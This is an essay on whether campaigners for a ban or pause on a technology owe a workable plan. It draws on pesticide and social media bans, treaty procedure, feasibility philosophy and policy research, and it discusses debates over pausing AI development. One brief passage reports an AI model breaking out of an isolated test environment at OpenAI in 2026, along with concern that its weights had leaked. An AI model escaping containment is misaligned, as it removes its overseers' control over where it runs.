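# Must People Who Want a Technology Restricted Supply a Workable Plan?

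## The question and the parts of a working restriction

People who call for a ban, phase-out or pause on a technology are often told that there is no plan. This can mean that nobody has defined what the restriction would cover, that nobody could enforce it, or that nobody knows what the technology's users would do instead. The objection rests on the claim that anyone who wants a technology restricted must first supply a workable plan, and that a demand without one can be dismissed. A restriction is any rule that bans, caps, phases out or pauses a technology or one of its uses. A plan is workable if the responsible bodies could carry it out at a cost they would accept, with enough compliance for the restriction to serve its purpose.

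The claim is relevant to the campaigns over landmines, CFCs (the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer), nuclear tests, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, and to the current dispute over calls to halt or slow advanced AI. What the claim requires is easier to see in a smaller case.

### Three levels of demand

In a hypothetical town among apple orchards, growers spray an insecticide called K, and some residents worry about their bees and about spray drifting over the school playground. These residents could put their case to the town council at three levels of detail.

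"Ban K in our town" is a broad demand, which states a goal but not how to reach it. A specified demand adds a few testable terms without full legal text, such as no spraying of K within 100 metres of the school from next March and none anywhere in the town within three years. A blueprint is a full draft of the rule, in this case a by-law written by the residents. It would define K by its active ingredient so that the rule also covers new brand names. It would also set out what growers may no longer do and what records they must keep, let an inspector sample leaves, fix the fines, and set up a fund for growers who switch.

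Real demands do not always fit on one rung. Mals, a municipality of about 5,100 people in the Italian Alps, held a referendum on pesticides in 2014. PAN Europe's *Mals in Vinschgau / Malles Venosta Referendum* reproduces the ballot question, which asked voters to approve an amendment to the township's articles that opened with the precautionary principle. Voters were therefore considering more than a slogan, but the municipal council did not set detailed rules for growers until 2016.

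### Six mechanisms

A restriction has six working parts, or mechanisms: scope, legal text, timetable, substitutes and money, compliance checks, and revision. Recent bans on pesticides and on children's use of social media show what goes wrong when one is missing or badly designed.

A restriction's scope is the set of products, uses and people it covers. If the scope is too narrow, users switch to another product. India banned the insecticide endosulfan in 2011. The ban mattered for suicide prevention as well as farming, because many people in India poison themselves with pesticides. Police recorded over 20,000 such deaths in 2015. According to *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India*, pesticide suicides fell after the ban and total suicides fell a little, but many other highly hazardous pesticides stayed on sale, which probably weakened the effect. Scope can also be too wide. In July 2026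 the French parliament barred children under fifteen from social media, and on 14 August the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck the ban down. The law exempted online encyclopedias and a few educational and open-source services. As UK Human Rights Blog's *French Constitutional Council rules that measures to protect minors from social media* (2026) explains, it still covered hobby-sharing sites and games with strong social features, whose risks to children nobody had established.

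The legal text makes a restriction binding, and it has to come from a body with the power to do that. Mals ran into trouble on this point. In its referendum, 76% of voters backed a pesticide ban on a turnout of 69%, but the mayor said it was unclear whether a municipality could issue one, as stol.it's *Malser Gemeinderat stimmt für das Pestizidverbot* reported. The council therefore wrote into the township's articles that the ban applied "within the legal possibilities". Its 2016 regulation prohibited only the most toxic class of pesticides and imposed a 50-metre rule on the use of all the others. On the small local plots, this was nearly a total ban, according to organic-market.info's *David against Goliath in the Vinschgau Region*. Two months later a court in Bolzano declared the referendum unlawful. The municipality's case was still before Italy's Council of State in 2024, and *Local Community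 Engagement in Pesticide Regulation* (2026) examines that court's judgment.

A timetable says when the duties begin and in what steps. Sri Lanka largely lacked one in April 2021, when the government banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides all at once, although earlier policy had envisaged a gradual shift. Farmers could not get enough organic fertiliser, rice and plantation crops suffered severe losses, and the government lifted the fertiliser ban in November. In South Korea, deaths fell month by month after the authorities stopped sales of the weedkiller paraquat. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* attributes the gradual decline to stocks slowly running out. Figures from the first weeks would therefore have understated the ban's eventual effect.

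A slower transition alone would not have solved Sri Lanka's problem. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025), in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, worked out how much organic fertiliser the country could produce, and it did not supply enough nitrogen for rice and the plantation crops in any of their scenarios. Even with a stepwise transition, the government would have had to import organic fertiliser, at a higher cost in foreign currency than the chemical kind. The country lacked both a substitute and the money to pay for it. The fourth mechanism is therefore an answer to what users will do instead and who will pay.

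A restriction has to be narrow enough to leave farmers something to farm with, but broad enough that the substitutes don't do the same harm. Sri Lanka had managed this before 2021. Between 2008 and 2011 it banned the agricultural use of three specific pesticides, and *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that suicides by all methods were 21% lower over the following five years. Bangladesh banned the most toxic class of pesticides in 2000. Pesticide use kept rising, but the pesticide suicide rate fell by 65% between 1996 and 2014, from 6.3 to 2.2 per 100,000 people. *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh* found that the bans did this without hampering farm output. The contrast with Sri Lanka's 2021 ban is clear, but these are before-and-after studies, and other things were changing in both countries, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

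Compliance checks let somebody find out who is breaking the rule. In treaties the usual word is verification, the means by which the parties check on one another. Without checks, honest growers in the invented town would carry the cost while their neighbours sprayed at dusk. Checks also have costs of their own, and these fall on people whom the rule was never aimed at. To keep under-fifteens off social media, a platform must ask every adult for proof of age. The French law did not define the conditions, limits or safeguards for those checks, and Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action* lists this among the Constitutional Council's three reasons for rejecting the ban. (The others were the wide scope and the lack of any way for parents to make exceptions.)

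The last mechanism is revision, which lets the rule change as evidence and circumstances change. France's ban on acetamiprid, an insecticide that harms pollinators, dates from 2018. Growers of hazelnuts, beet, cherries, apples and pears wanted to use it again, arguing that no satisfactory alternative existed, and an Assemblée nationale report accepted their argument. Parliament passed an exemption in 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck it down because it covered every branch of farming and had no necessary time limit, according to a digest by Italy's Corte costituzionale. The Conseil d'État, which advises on French legislation, set out the terms of a later, narrower bill in its opinion. The bill would have allowed acetamiprid and a second insecticide, flupyradifurone, on three threatened crops for three years with no renewal, and only if alternatives were absent or clearly inadequate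 and there was a research plan for finding them. A published opinion would have had to be updated every year, and the government would have had to repeal the exemption if any condition lapsed.

An emergency farm law passed in July 2026 lets the health agency authorise both insecticides "on an exceptional basis" and under conditions. The environment minister opposed it and announced her resignation as soon as the Senate had voted, according to Gutkind's *Emergency farm law adopted* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld the law this time, and in October a committee of the National Assembly rejected a bill to undo it, according to LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*. Revision can weaken a restriction as easily as repair it, and a campaign that leaves revision to others may find its ban reopened eight years later.

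### Three meanings of "must"

When somebody tells the residents that they must have a plan, the word can carry three meanings, and people slide between them without noticing.

"Must" can mean that the residents have a duty to supply a plan. The growers stand to lose income, so perhaps the residents owe them an explanation of how the growers would manage before asking the council to act. It can also mean that the residents need a plan to win, because the council will vote no without one, or that the restriction needs a plan to work, because a by-law passed without one will leave the bees and the playground no better off.

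Whether campaigners need a plan to win a restriction, whether the restriction needs one to work, and whether the campaigners have a duty to supply it are separate questions. Suppose the residents collect signatures under "Ban K in our town" and the council, with an election coming, votes yes. They did not need a plan to win, but the by-law will fail unless somebody defines K, sets a date, finds the growers something else to spray and sends out an inspector. The town's lawyer, the regional farm adviser or the growers' own cooperative, which knows best how long an orchard takes to change over, could do some of this work. Now suppose instead that the residents spend a year on an excellent plan, publish it, and lose because the growers have more friends on the council. The residents have met any duty they had to supply a plan, and theirs would have worked, but the growers still spray K. Neither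 outcome settles whether the residents had such a duty, which is a moral question. A resident may say that the council owes the growers a plan because it has the staff and will impose the rule, while a grower may reply that the residents owe them one because they asked for the ban.

Under the third meaning, a restriction needs a drafter, meaning a person or body that writes the mechanism that is then adopted, but the drafter need not be the people who asked for the restriction. Professional drafters can also leave the mechanism out. The French social media ban came out of a national parliament, yet it reached the Constitutional Council with nothing in it on how age checks should work. Annabelle Richard, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the Council had not rejected the principle of restricting under-fifteens' access, and thought a revised version would have a good chance of becoming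 law. Supporters lost a victory they had already won because the mechanisms were missing, but lawmakers can still write them.

### Four measures of success

"Success" needs the same care. Adoption means the responsible body has agreed to the rule. Participation means the states (or, in the town's case, the farms) that matter have joined it. Compliance means they obey it, and effect means the harm decreases.

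A restriction can do well on one measure and badly on another. The council in the invented town adopts its by-law, and K is now banned there. Participation is poor because the largest orchard lies just outside the boundary and keeps spraying. Compliance is patchy because some growers inside the town secretly use up old stock. The rest obey but switch to another insecticide that is just as bad for bees, so the ban has almost no effect.

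Adopting a restriction takes a single decision by a few people, but its effect depends on what many people do for years afterwards, often against their own interest. Rules are probably also easier to agree to without the parts that make them effective, because those parts are expensive. In 2010 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a code of practice to limit rich countries' recruitment of health workers from poor ones. When researchers asked informants in four high-income countries about it eleven months later, and again after four years, most said that no significant change in policy had followed. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* explains this with three conditions drawn from earlier work on global health agreements: incentives that suit the participants' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise departures, and advocacy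 groups with the resources to push for implementation. The third condition depends on campaigners continuing to work after adoption, when most campaigns have already declared victory.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-sixteens, in force since 10 December 2025, shows how slowly evidence about compliance and effects can arrive after a restriction is adopted. After three months, the declines in use were modest. The share of under-sixteens with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who used social media, with or without an account, had fallen from 85.9% to 81.5%. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, warned against using these figures to judge whether the platforms had complied, because the legal test is whether each company took "reasonable steps". It also said that three months was too early to judge whether the policy had achieved its aims.

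### How states make a treaty

Most of the historical campaigns ended in treaties, which come into effect more slowly after adoption because each state decides separately whether to join. The process starts with a mandate, a decision to open negotiations. Governments also authorise their own negotiators; in Australia, for example, the lead minister must get the foreign minister's permission, according to Rule of Law Education Centre's *Steps to implement an International Treaty*. Whoever then proposes a draft text has an advantage, since the other delegations have to argue for changes to it. If the states agree on the wording, they adopt a final text, which does not yet bind them. A state usually signs first and ratifies later, generally after approval at home. Ratification is the act by which it consents to be bound, as Norwich University's *Understanding international law* explains. A state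 that missed the signing can accede afterwards with the same legal effect.

The treaty becomes law only when it enters into force, and only for the states that have consented to it. Treaties with many parties commonly enter into force after a fixed number of states consent, according to the *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO). The number is a political choice. A low number brings the treaty into force quickly but with few members, while a high number, or a list of named states that must all ratify, lets reluctant states delay it.

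Negotiators don't have to settle every mechanism at once. They can start with a framework treaty that sets general obligations, then add protocols, which are further treaties on particular subjects, as they reach agreement on each one. For example, the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention adopted a protocol against illicit trade in 2012, and it has been in force since 2018 (*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*).

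## The argument that advocates owe a plan, and the replies

People who tell campaigners to come back with a plan rarely set out their reasoning in full. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A restriction that nobody can carry out does no good and may do harm.
2. Anyone who proposes to restrict other people must show that the benefits outweigh the costs.
3. Nobody can show this until somebody has specified the mechanisms.

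Therefore advocates must supply a workable plan.

The conclusion is about duty, so a campaign that won without a plan would not refute it. But it doesn't quite follow from the premises, which show at most that somebody has to specify the mechanisms before a restriction takes effect. To conclude that the residents of the orchard town must do this, one has to add that nobody else will, and that it must be done before the residents ask for a ban rather than before the council votes on one. People who make the argument usually leave out both additions.

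### Bans that nobody can carry out

Sri Lanka's overnight switch to organic farming is the obvious example of an unworkable restriction doing harm. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause on AI development in 2023, feared that a partial pause could do similar harm. Belrose calculated that if governments stopped companies from training larger models but did not restrict chip makers, better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that power at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults.

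Opponents of a ban often say that people will never obey it. The philosopher David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, separates "can't do", which he accepts as cancelling a requirement, from "won't do", which does not. On his account a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. A grower who calls it impossible to raise apples without the insecticide K may mean that he tried and lost the crop, or only that he does not intend to try. Estlund also points out that what people can bring themselves to do depends on the threats and incentives around them, so a fine or a subsidy may turn a "won't" into a "will". (Some threats would be too oppressive to use, even if they worked.)

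This helps the residents less than it first seems. Estlund is defending standards of justice, and he concedes that an institutional proposal is "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. A by-law is such a proposal. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) describes two surgeons, Slice and Patch, who are both going golfing. Their patient will live if Slice cuts and Patch stitches, and will die without much pain if nobody operates. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony, so Slice should not cut if Patch will be golfing. Similarly, a ban without substitutes or inspectors may leave people worse off than no ban.

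Yet it seems wrong to say that nobody has failed the patient. Estlund proposes a requirement that covers the two acts together, under which neither surgeon has an obligation until the other acts. He does not apply this to campaigns, but it fits them rather well. If demanding a restriction and drafting it are two halves of one job, then the residents would not owe a plan alone. They would share the duty with the council's staff, and each side would have to do its part once the other acted.

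Another reply to the premise is that "nobody can carry it out" may be true when the demand is made and false a few years later. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, divides obstacles into hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, and soft ones, such as economic arrangements and political culture. Soft constraints make success less likely, but people can change them. When a soft constraint blocks something that justice requires, Gilabert argues, people have "dynamic duties" to expand what they are able to do. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of someone who speaks no Portuguese but can enrol in a class. She also notes that somebody living under slavery might have asked whether emancipation was feasible, and that we now know it was.

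Some bans have worked this way. Substitutes for CFCs, for example, reached the market after governments had agreed on controls. But the famous successes are a biased sample, because nobody keeps a list of the bans that everyone called impossible and that did turn out to be impossible. The Sri Lankan shortage was close to a hard constraint, at least in the short run, because campaigning could not have increased the nitrogen in the country's compost by the next season.

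Anca Gheaus, in *The feasibility constraint on the concept of justice*, argues that justice may require things we cannot achieve. She thinks such a standard can still guide action, provided that nobody can ever be certain of the limits of collective action. That uncertainty counts against both opponents who are sure that a ban is impossible and campaigners who are sure that substitutes will be found.

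People also misjudge feasibility in predictable ways. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, lists cases in which people call something infeasible because it is unlikely, because they think it is wrong, or because they have substituted a harder version of it. In his example of substitution, people dismiss a carbon-neutral economy because achieving one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Growers make the same substitution when they reject a ban on K because they could not keep the same harvest at the same cost.

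A prediction that a rule will fail therefore needs its own evidence, and it deserves less weight if it was made before anyone tried to draft the rule. These arguments do not justify a rule that will in fact fail.

### Who has to prove what

Belrose began the case against a pause by hoping readers would accept that "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium". Governments don't enforce pauses on most new technologies, Belrose argued, so people should ask for something this heavy-handed only if its benefits clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks.

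This argument rests on the decent principle that anyone who imposes a burden on others should justify it. A ban on K would burden the growers, but the growers were already burdening the people who use the school playground. Whether the residents or the growers count as imposing the burden depends on whether one starts from the proposed ban or from the growers' use of K.

Licensing systems put the initial burden of proof on the maker. A company must satisfy a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and a patient who distrusts the drug doesn't have to prove anything. Belrose is right that most technologies don't work like this. But people who call for a restriction are often asking for that to change, so that makers need approval before they sell the technology instead of being free to sell it until someone objects. The current default can't settle the matter,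 because it is what the two sides disagree about.

The policy researcher David Manheim proposed such a move in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), which he wrote for the same online debate as Belrose. He wanted every country to pass a law, taking effect in 2025, banning the training or deployment of AI systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, unless an international body with the power to refuse had reviewed them. Developers would have had to apply, and nobody would have had to prove in advance that a particular model was dangerous. Manheim also wrote that any decision, including a decision to move slowly on regulation, "needs to be justified, not excused".

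One good reason to place the burden on the maker is that the maker has the evidence. In 2026 an AI model broke out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI. The AI researcher David Krueger said that OpenAI had to show with very high confidence that the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, had not left the company's servers, however unlikely outsiders thought a leak was. Only OpenAI had the full logs, so if outsiders had been required to prove a leak, they would almost certainly have been unable to.

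Demanding a plan can shift the burden onto the critic. Geuss (2012), in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, starts from the common feeling that merely negative criticism is irresponsible. On his account, a full criticism says what is wrong with something and gives reasons. Constructive criticism must also meet a further condition, which has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the critic must say concretely what would have to be different for the complaint to lapse. In the stronger, the critic must tell the responsible person which steps to take. Geuss imagines that an incompetent surgeon has killed his aunt. He can criticise the surgeon without knowing what would have kept her alive, let alone how to perform the operation.

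Geuss then imagines criticising the directors of the oil company BP for wasteful policies. The directors could sincerely reply that the criticism isn't constructive, since a BP that followed it would go bankrupt and Shell would take its place. Perhaps the only real remedy is that companies like BP should not exist, which the directors are unlikely to accept. So if criticism must be constructive by the directors' standards, the directors get to decide which criticisms count. Geuss allows that asking for constructive criticism can also be a useful reminder that something has to be done. But he says that giving in to the demand can be as irresponsible as mindless destruction, and that nobody can settle in advance which attitude fits a given case.

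His argument applies better to criticism than to bans. A nephew who blames a surgeon takes nothing away from anyone, while a resident who wants K banned is asking the council to use its power against the growers. But the nephew would also be seeking a restriction if he asked the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, to stop the surgeon from operating. He still wouldn't need to know how to operate. He would need some reason to believe that patients would be better off without this surgeon, and he may not have one if the next surgeon is three hundred miles away. Advocates of a restriction need to know what will happen once the thing stops, which doesn't require knowing how to do it properly.

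### How much detail the proof needs

Manheim partly agreed with the premise that nobody can weigh a policy's costs and benefits until somebody has specified its mechanisms. He thought it "not particularly meaningful" to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details, and he complained that the discussion of an AI moratorium left out what it would include, when and how it would work, and what the next steps were. In 2023 he knew of no concrete proposal for a pause that he could support, because there were no clear criteria, no agreement from the necessary parties, and no way to monitor those parties.

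But he declined to dictate what governments should ban. He expected countries with different views to negotiate that, with help from specialists in governance and AI. His demand specified a size threshold, a date and a reviewing body, but left others to set the standards for passing the review. A campaigner who made a similar demand would still be some way short of a full plan.

Advocates can meet the burden without a detailed plan by showing that at least one workable design exists. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, does this for health care in the United States. Britain has a publicly funded health service and Switzerland has private insurance, and Silva regards both as better and cheaper than the American system. He concludes that the obstacle to reform in America is political culture and vested interests rather than a lack of resources. The residents could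 argue similarly if growers in the next valley had given up K ten years ago and still sold apples at a profit.

Residents without such a neighbour could instead state the conditions that any acceptable rule must meet. They might say that no spray may reach the playground, that no family should have to sell its orchard, and that the growers may work out the rest. This leaves the design to people who know more, but the conditions may conflict. Silva reports an objection by the philosopher David Wiens that two goals may each be achievable alone but not together. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban had this problem, as the nitrogen calculations showed. A list of conditions is therefore good evidence only after somebody has checked that one rule could satisfy them all.

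The residents may be unable to do this checking. Silva stresses that feasibility depends on who is acting. A senator who wants a health bill to pass has only to vote for it, whereas a small group of volunteers has to change the minds of voters and politicians. The parties differ just as much in what they know. The growers' cooperative knows its orchards, the manufacturer knows what else is in its pipeline, and the council can order both of them to answer questions. If the residents have to prove their case using facts that only their opponents hold, the opponents can win by withholding them. Thaler, in *Deep Contextualism and Radical Criticism*, argues that Geuss asks political philosophers for both close attention to context and radical criticism, and that these demands are different enough to call for a division of labour. Campaigners and drafters may need to divide their work for much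 the same reason.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish three levels at which people can ask whether something is feasible: core principles, the institutions that would put them into practice, and the reforms that would lead to those institutions. They also describe two tests, a categorical one that rules options out and a comparative one that ranks them. Opponents who ask for a plan usually apply the categorical test to institutions, rejecting a restriction unless its advocates can show a design that works. Lawford-Smith thinks this test is nearly useless in politics, where most options are neither certain nor impossible and the task is to rank them. The residents might find that a spray-free strip around the school has much better prospects than a town-wide ban, which might give them good reason to ask for the strip. They would still need some detail to make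 the comparison, but much less than a by-law contains.

### The cracked bridge

Suppose residents of a river town find a crack in their bridge, and an engineer confirms that the bridge could fall. The residents demand that the council close it. They have no traffic plan, but there is another bridge twenty minutes downstream. The council would be foolish to refuse because the residents have no plan. An unplanned closure can do little worse than jam the roads for a few weeks, and council staff can work on that once the bridge is shut.

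Suppose instead that this bridge is the only road to the hospital. To use invented figures, say it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on any given day, with ten people on it. Leaving it open then leads to 0.01 expected deaths a day. If two emergency patients cross each day, and one in fifty of them would die if they could not get through, closing it leads to 0.04 expected deaths a day, four times as many. Closing the bridge without a plan is now worse than leaving it open, even though the crack is the same and the residents are just as sincere.

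If the engineer revises the daily chance of collapse to 1 in 100, leaving the bridge open would cause an expected 0.1 deaths a day, and the council should close it at once, even without a plan. Closing it is the better choice whenever the daily chance is above 1 in 250. So the answer depends on how dangerous it is to keep the bridge open and how much harm closing it does before someone finds another way to reach the hospital.

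A little planning can beat both options. The council could keep everyone off the bridge except ambulances, which would cross one at a time. Patients would still reach the hospital, and almost nobody would be on the bridge if it fell. The residents or the ambulance service might think of this, but only an engineer can say whether the bridge will bear an ambulance. The council needs this plan before it acts, but the residents can raise the alarm without it. Southwood similarly thinks an infeasible demand is no use for settling what to do, but may still be perfectly good for holding people to account.

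The right choice also depends on how the council would behave. Suppose the ambulance service could set up an emergency post on the near bank within a day. A sensible council would keep the bridge open until the post was ready, then close it. But if the council will prepare nothing until the bridge is shut, closing it tonight causes an expected 0.04 deaths in total, while leaving it open causes 0.01 for each day the council delays. If the delay would last more than four days, closing the bridge tonight leads to fewer deaths, even without a plan. Campaigners who say that a plan will follow once the ban is in place are assuming a council of this second kind.

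Krueger has defended acting without a plan in an emergency. He compares stopping AI to putting out a house fire, which people do before they decide whether to go on living there or when to light the stove again. He wants to put off questions about what happens after a halt, such as how long it should last and how to decide when to resume. Postponing those seems reasonable if the danger is as great as he believes. The comparison gives less support to a halt that nobody knows how to carry out, because the owner of a burning house can call a fire brigade that already has hoses, training and a plan. Manheim used the same image to make the opposite point, that turning on the sink is no way to fight a real fire.

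How closely AI resembles the hospital bridge depends on which systems a restriction would stop. Many people already rely on AI systems, and suddenly withdrawing all of them would do damage that nobody has planned for. Manheim's moratorium would have left existing systems running and stopped only more dangerous ones, so it is closer to the case of the bridge with another crossing downstream. Belrose's worry about hardware would still apply.

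Very high stakes don't remove the need for this comparison. Gilabert describes a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in one try. You should obviously draw, even though your chance is only 1 in 52. But drawing requires no sacrifice, and failing leaves your son no worse off than refusing would. The same reasoning supports a restriction with a 1 in 52 chance of working only if its failure would be as harmless.

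### What evidence could settle

Whether the maker or the objector should carry the burden of proof is a moral and political choice that the record of past bans cannot settle. Much of the rest of the argument depends on empirical claims.

The premise that unworkable restrictions do harm depends on what usually happens after a government adopts an incomplete ban. Officials may fill the gaps within a year or two, or the gaps may remain while the ban does damage or has no effect. It also matters how often obstacles that industry called insurmountable were overcome once a rule was coming, and whether the rule contributed. A substitute that was already in the laboratory before anyone campaigned for a restriction is poor evidence that demands create solutions.

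Manheim's complaint about missing details implies another testable claim, that vague demands lead to worse debates and perhaps fewer victories. Campaigns have varied enough in how specific their demands were for researchers to compare the results.

The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that nobody will write the plan if the advocates don't. Old drafts, minutes and votes can show who wrote the definitions, dates and inspection rules in existing restrictions. If campaigners wrote most of them, the assumption is well supported, and people who call for a ban with no idea how it would work are putting it at serious risk. The argument gives the job to the wrong people if most of them were written by diplomats, scientists and manufacturers.

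## Research on who writes policy and which demands succeed

Political scientists have studied for decades where the contents of new laws come from. Sociologists have separately studied which protest movements get what they want, and some recorded how narrow or specific the movements' demands were. Almost none of this research concerns treaties, and none of it was designed to test whether campaigners need a plan. But it is relevant to the assumption that nobody will write the plan if the advocates don't, and to the claim that vague demands fail.

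### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of where proposals come from in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He asked why people in and around the American government took up some subjects and ignored others. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* describes Kingdon's method as panel interviews with more than 240 participants, mainly in health and transport. Kingdon returned to the same people over time during the late 1970s. Because the participants didn't yet know which ideas would win, his evidence suffers less from hindsight than a history of one successful law would.

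In Kingdon's account, three streams of activity run side by side. In the problem stream, officials pay attention to very few of the conditions they could address, though a disaster or bad figures can draw their attention to one for a while. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, mostly out of public view. One suggests an idea in a report, others criticize it or combine it with something older, and the proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to people in the field. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups determine whether the people in power want to act.

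A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and energy in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain that attention shifts quickly between issues while a workable solution takes a long time to develop, so entrepreneurs have to prepare answers to problems that nobody is worrying about yet.

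In the orchard town, the regional farm adviser might have spent six years refining a rule on spray-free strips that no councillor wanted to hear about. Then, three weeks before a council election, several children fall ill after a windy day's spraying. The adviser now has a problem, a proposal and politicians with a reason to act. If she had started drafting when the children fell ill, she would not have finished before the election.

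Kingdon also divided the participants into two clusters. The visible cluster, which includes the president, leading members of Congress, the parties and the press, has the most influence over which subjects reach the agenda. The hidden cluster, which includes civil servants, congressional staff, academics and analysts, has the most influence over the proposals politicians choose from.

In one of his cases, the people who wanted medical costs to fall did not design the remedy. Around 1970 the Nixon administration was looking for a way to address rising medical costs. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor who ran a health policy group, proposed encouraging prepaid medical plans, which he called health maintenance organisations. Prepaid group practice had existed for decades, but Ellwood gave it a new name and brought it to officials, who took it up.

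On this account a proposal has to exist when the window opens, but it need not come from the campaigners. That weakens the argument that the residents owe the council a plan, but it also gives them a selfish reason to care about one. If the adviser's rule on strips is the only draft available that month, the council will probably adopt it, and the residents who wanted K gone from the whole town will have used up their window on someone else's proposal. Cairney (2017) says an entrepreneur must frame the problem, have a solution ready, and exploit the moment when policymakers have both motive and opportunity. Campaigners who can't write a solution could still look for a specialist who has one they can accept.

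### How well the account has held up

Kingdon's theory is very popular, but researchers have seldom tested it. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that an expert on the theory had chosen as good examples of its use, and only three tested clearly stated hypotheses. A larger review by Jones and colleagues covered 311 applications published since 2000, of which 39 had clear hypotheses and 88% were qualitative. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted another 334 applications between 2014 and 2022. They accept that earlier work often failed to define and measure its concepts consistently, and describe an international network of scholars that now works from shared hypotheses. A researcher who sets out to describe a law in terms of three streams will usually manage to do so, so the many case studies support the theory less than they seem to.

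In one of the more careful studies, Robinson and Eller surveyed participants in violence prevention policy in Texas schools and found the same people working on both the problem and the solutions. Three other studies in Cairney and Jones's set suggest that a policy entrepreneur can be more effective at a smaller or more local level. Kingdon's division of labour may therefore fit Washington better than a town of 5,000, where the person who complains about the spray may also sit on the committee that writes the by-law.

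Proposals can also come from other places. Six of the 41 studies, on the European Union, its member states and American states, stressed ideas from elsewhere, whereas Kingdon assumed that most solutions develop at home. Residents who can point to a by-law in a neighbouring town can use it as a draft for their own.

Michael Howlett's study of Canada found that routine windows for policy change, which follow regular events such as elections, were far more common than random ones. A campaign that expects its chance at the next election can raise the alarm now and find someone to draft a policy by a known date, which it couldn't do if it were waiting for an accident.

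Cairney and Jones cite several studies showing that governments sometimes adopt a solution while it is still vague, the finding that most challenges the demand that a plan come first. In these cases a more detailed solution had to follow, perhaps at another level of government, with its own window of opportunity and its own policy entrepreneurs. So a broad demand can win a broad decision, although the later effort to settle the details may fail. One study of China identified technical infeasibility as a factor in change, which Cairney and Jones say almost contradicts a key part of Kingdon's theory.

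Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two political scientists who built on Kingdon's work, also described a faster kind of change. Long stable periods give way to bursts in which an issue moves to new decision-makers who have no commitment to the existing policy and may accept a radical proposal without years of softening up. This would help campaigners for a ban, since a ministry that promotes a technology is unlikely to ban it.

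Practical advice still reflects the idea that a proposal must fit its moment. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes four strategies for policymakers and explains that the right one depends on the problem, the policy and the political context. The strategies only cover the process up to adoption, and a separate literature covers what happens afterward.

### Detailed plans also fail

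In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, an American federal agency, announced about $23 million in grants and loans for public works in Oakland, California, such as an aircraft hangar and a port terminal. The projects were meant to create some 3,000 jobs, chiefly for unemployed black residents. The agency had money, legal authority, named projects and a procedure under which employers had to submit hiring plans. Hardly anyone opposed it. Three years later it had spent only a small part of the money and created very few jobs.

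In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky explained the failure by counting the agreements the programme needed. They listed 30 points at which somebody had to make a decision, and about 70 separate clearances in all. A plan that is reasonable at every step can fail because it has so many steps. If each clearance independently had a 95% chance of going through, the chance of all 70 going through would be just under 3%. At 99% each, it would still be only about 49%.

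The arithmetic is too pessimistic, as Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982, because officials can try again. If each clearance has a 95% chance and the agency may ask twice, the chance of getting it rises to 99.75%, and the chance of getting all 70 to about 84%. Clearances aren't independent either, since an office that has agreed to one part of a project is often more willing to agree to the next. The calculation is still a useful test of a blueprint, because added detail may settle questions that would otherwise need a later agreement, or it may add offices whose consent the plan requires. A by-law that one inspector can apply has better prospects than a more thorough one that needs signatures from the water board, the school and the growers' bank.

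Richard Matland, another political scientist, proposed in 1995 that the right amount of detail depends on conflict. He sorted policies by how ambiguous they are and how much the parties disagree, and argued that a different factor mainly determines the result in each of the four combinations:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Resources: it works if there is enough money and staff | Power: it works if somebody can compel or buy compliance |
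| **Ambiguous policy** | Local conditions: each place tries its own version | Strength of local coalitions: often little more than a symbol |

If the growers are willing to give up K but nobody knows what will replace it, a loose by-law could work well. Different orchards would try different things, and the council could tighten the rule as it learned. Scholars of experimentalist governance recommend this approach for such problems. If the growers are hostile, a loose by-law will probably change nothing. With a precise one, an inspector would at least know what to look for, but the growers still won't obey if the council is afraid to fine them.

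Matland also observed that ambiguity often reduces conflict, because parties can agree to wording that each interprets differently. The council in Mals did something like this when it wrote that its pesticide ban applied "within the legal possibilities". Campaigners who insist on full detail at the start may therefore lose a vote they could have won, while those who accept vagueness may end up with a rule that has no force. Matland's scheme doesn't show which loss is worse in a given case, but it implies that opponents hostile enough to defeat a vague rule will also fight hardest against a clear one.

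### Groups with one issue and groups with several

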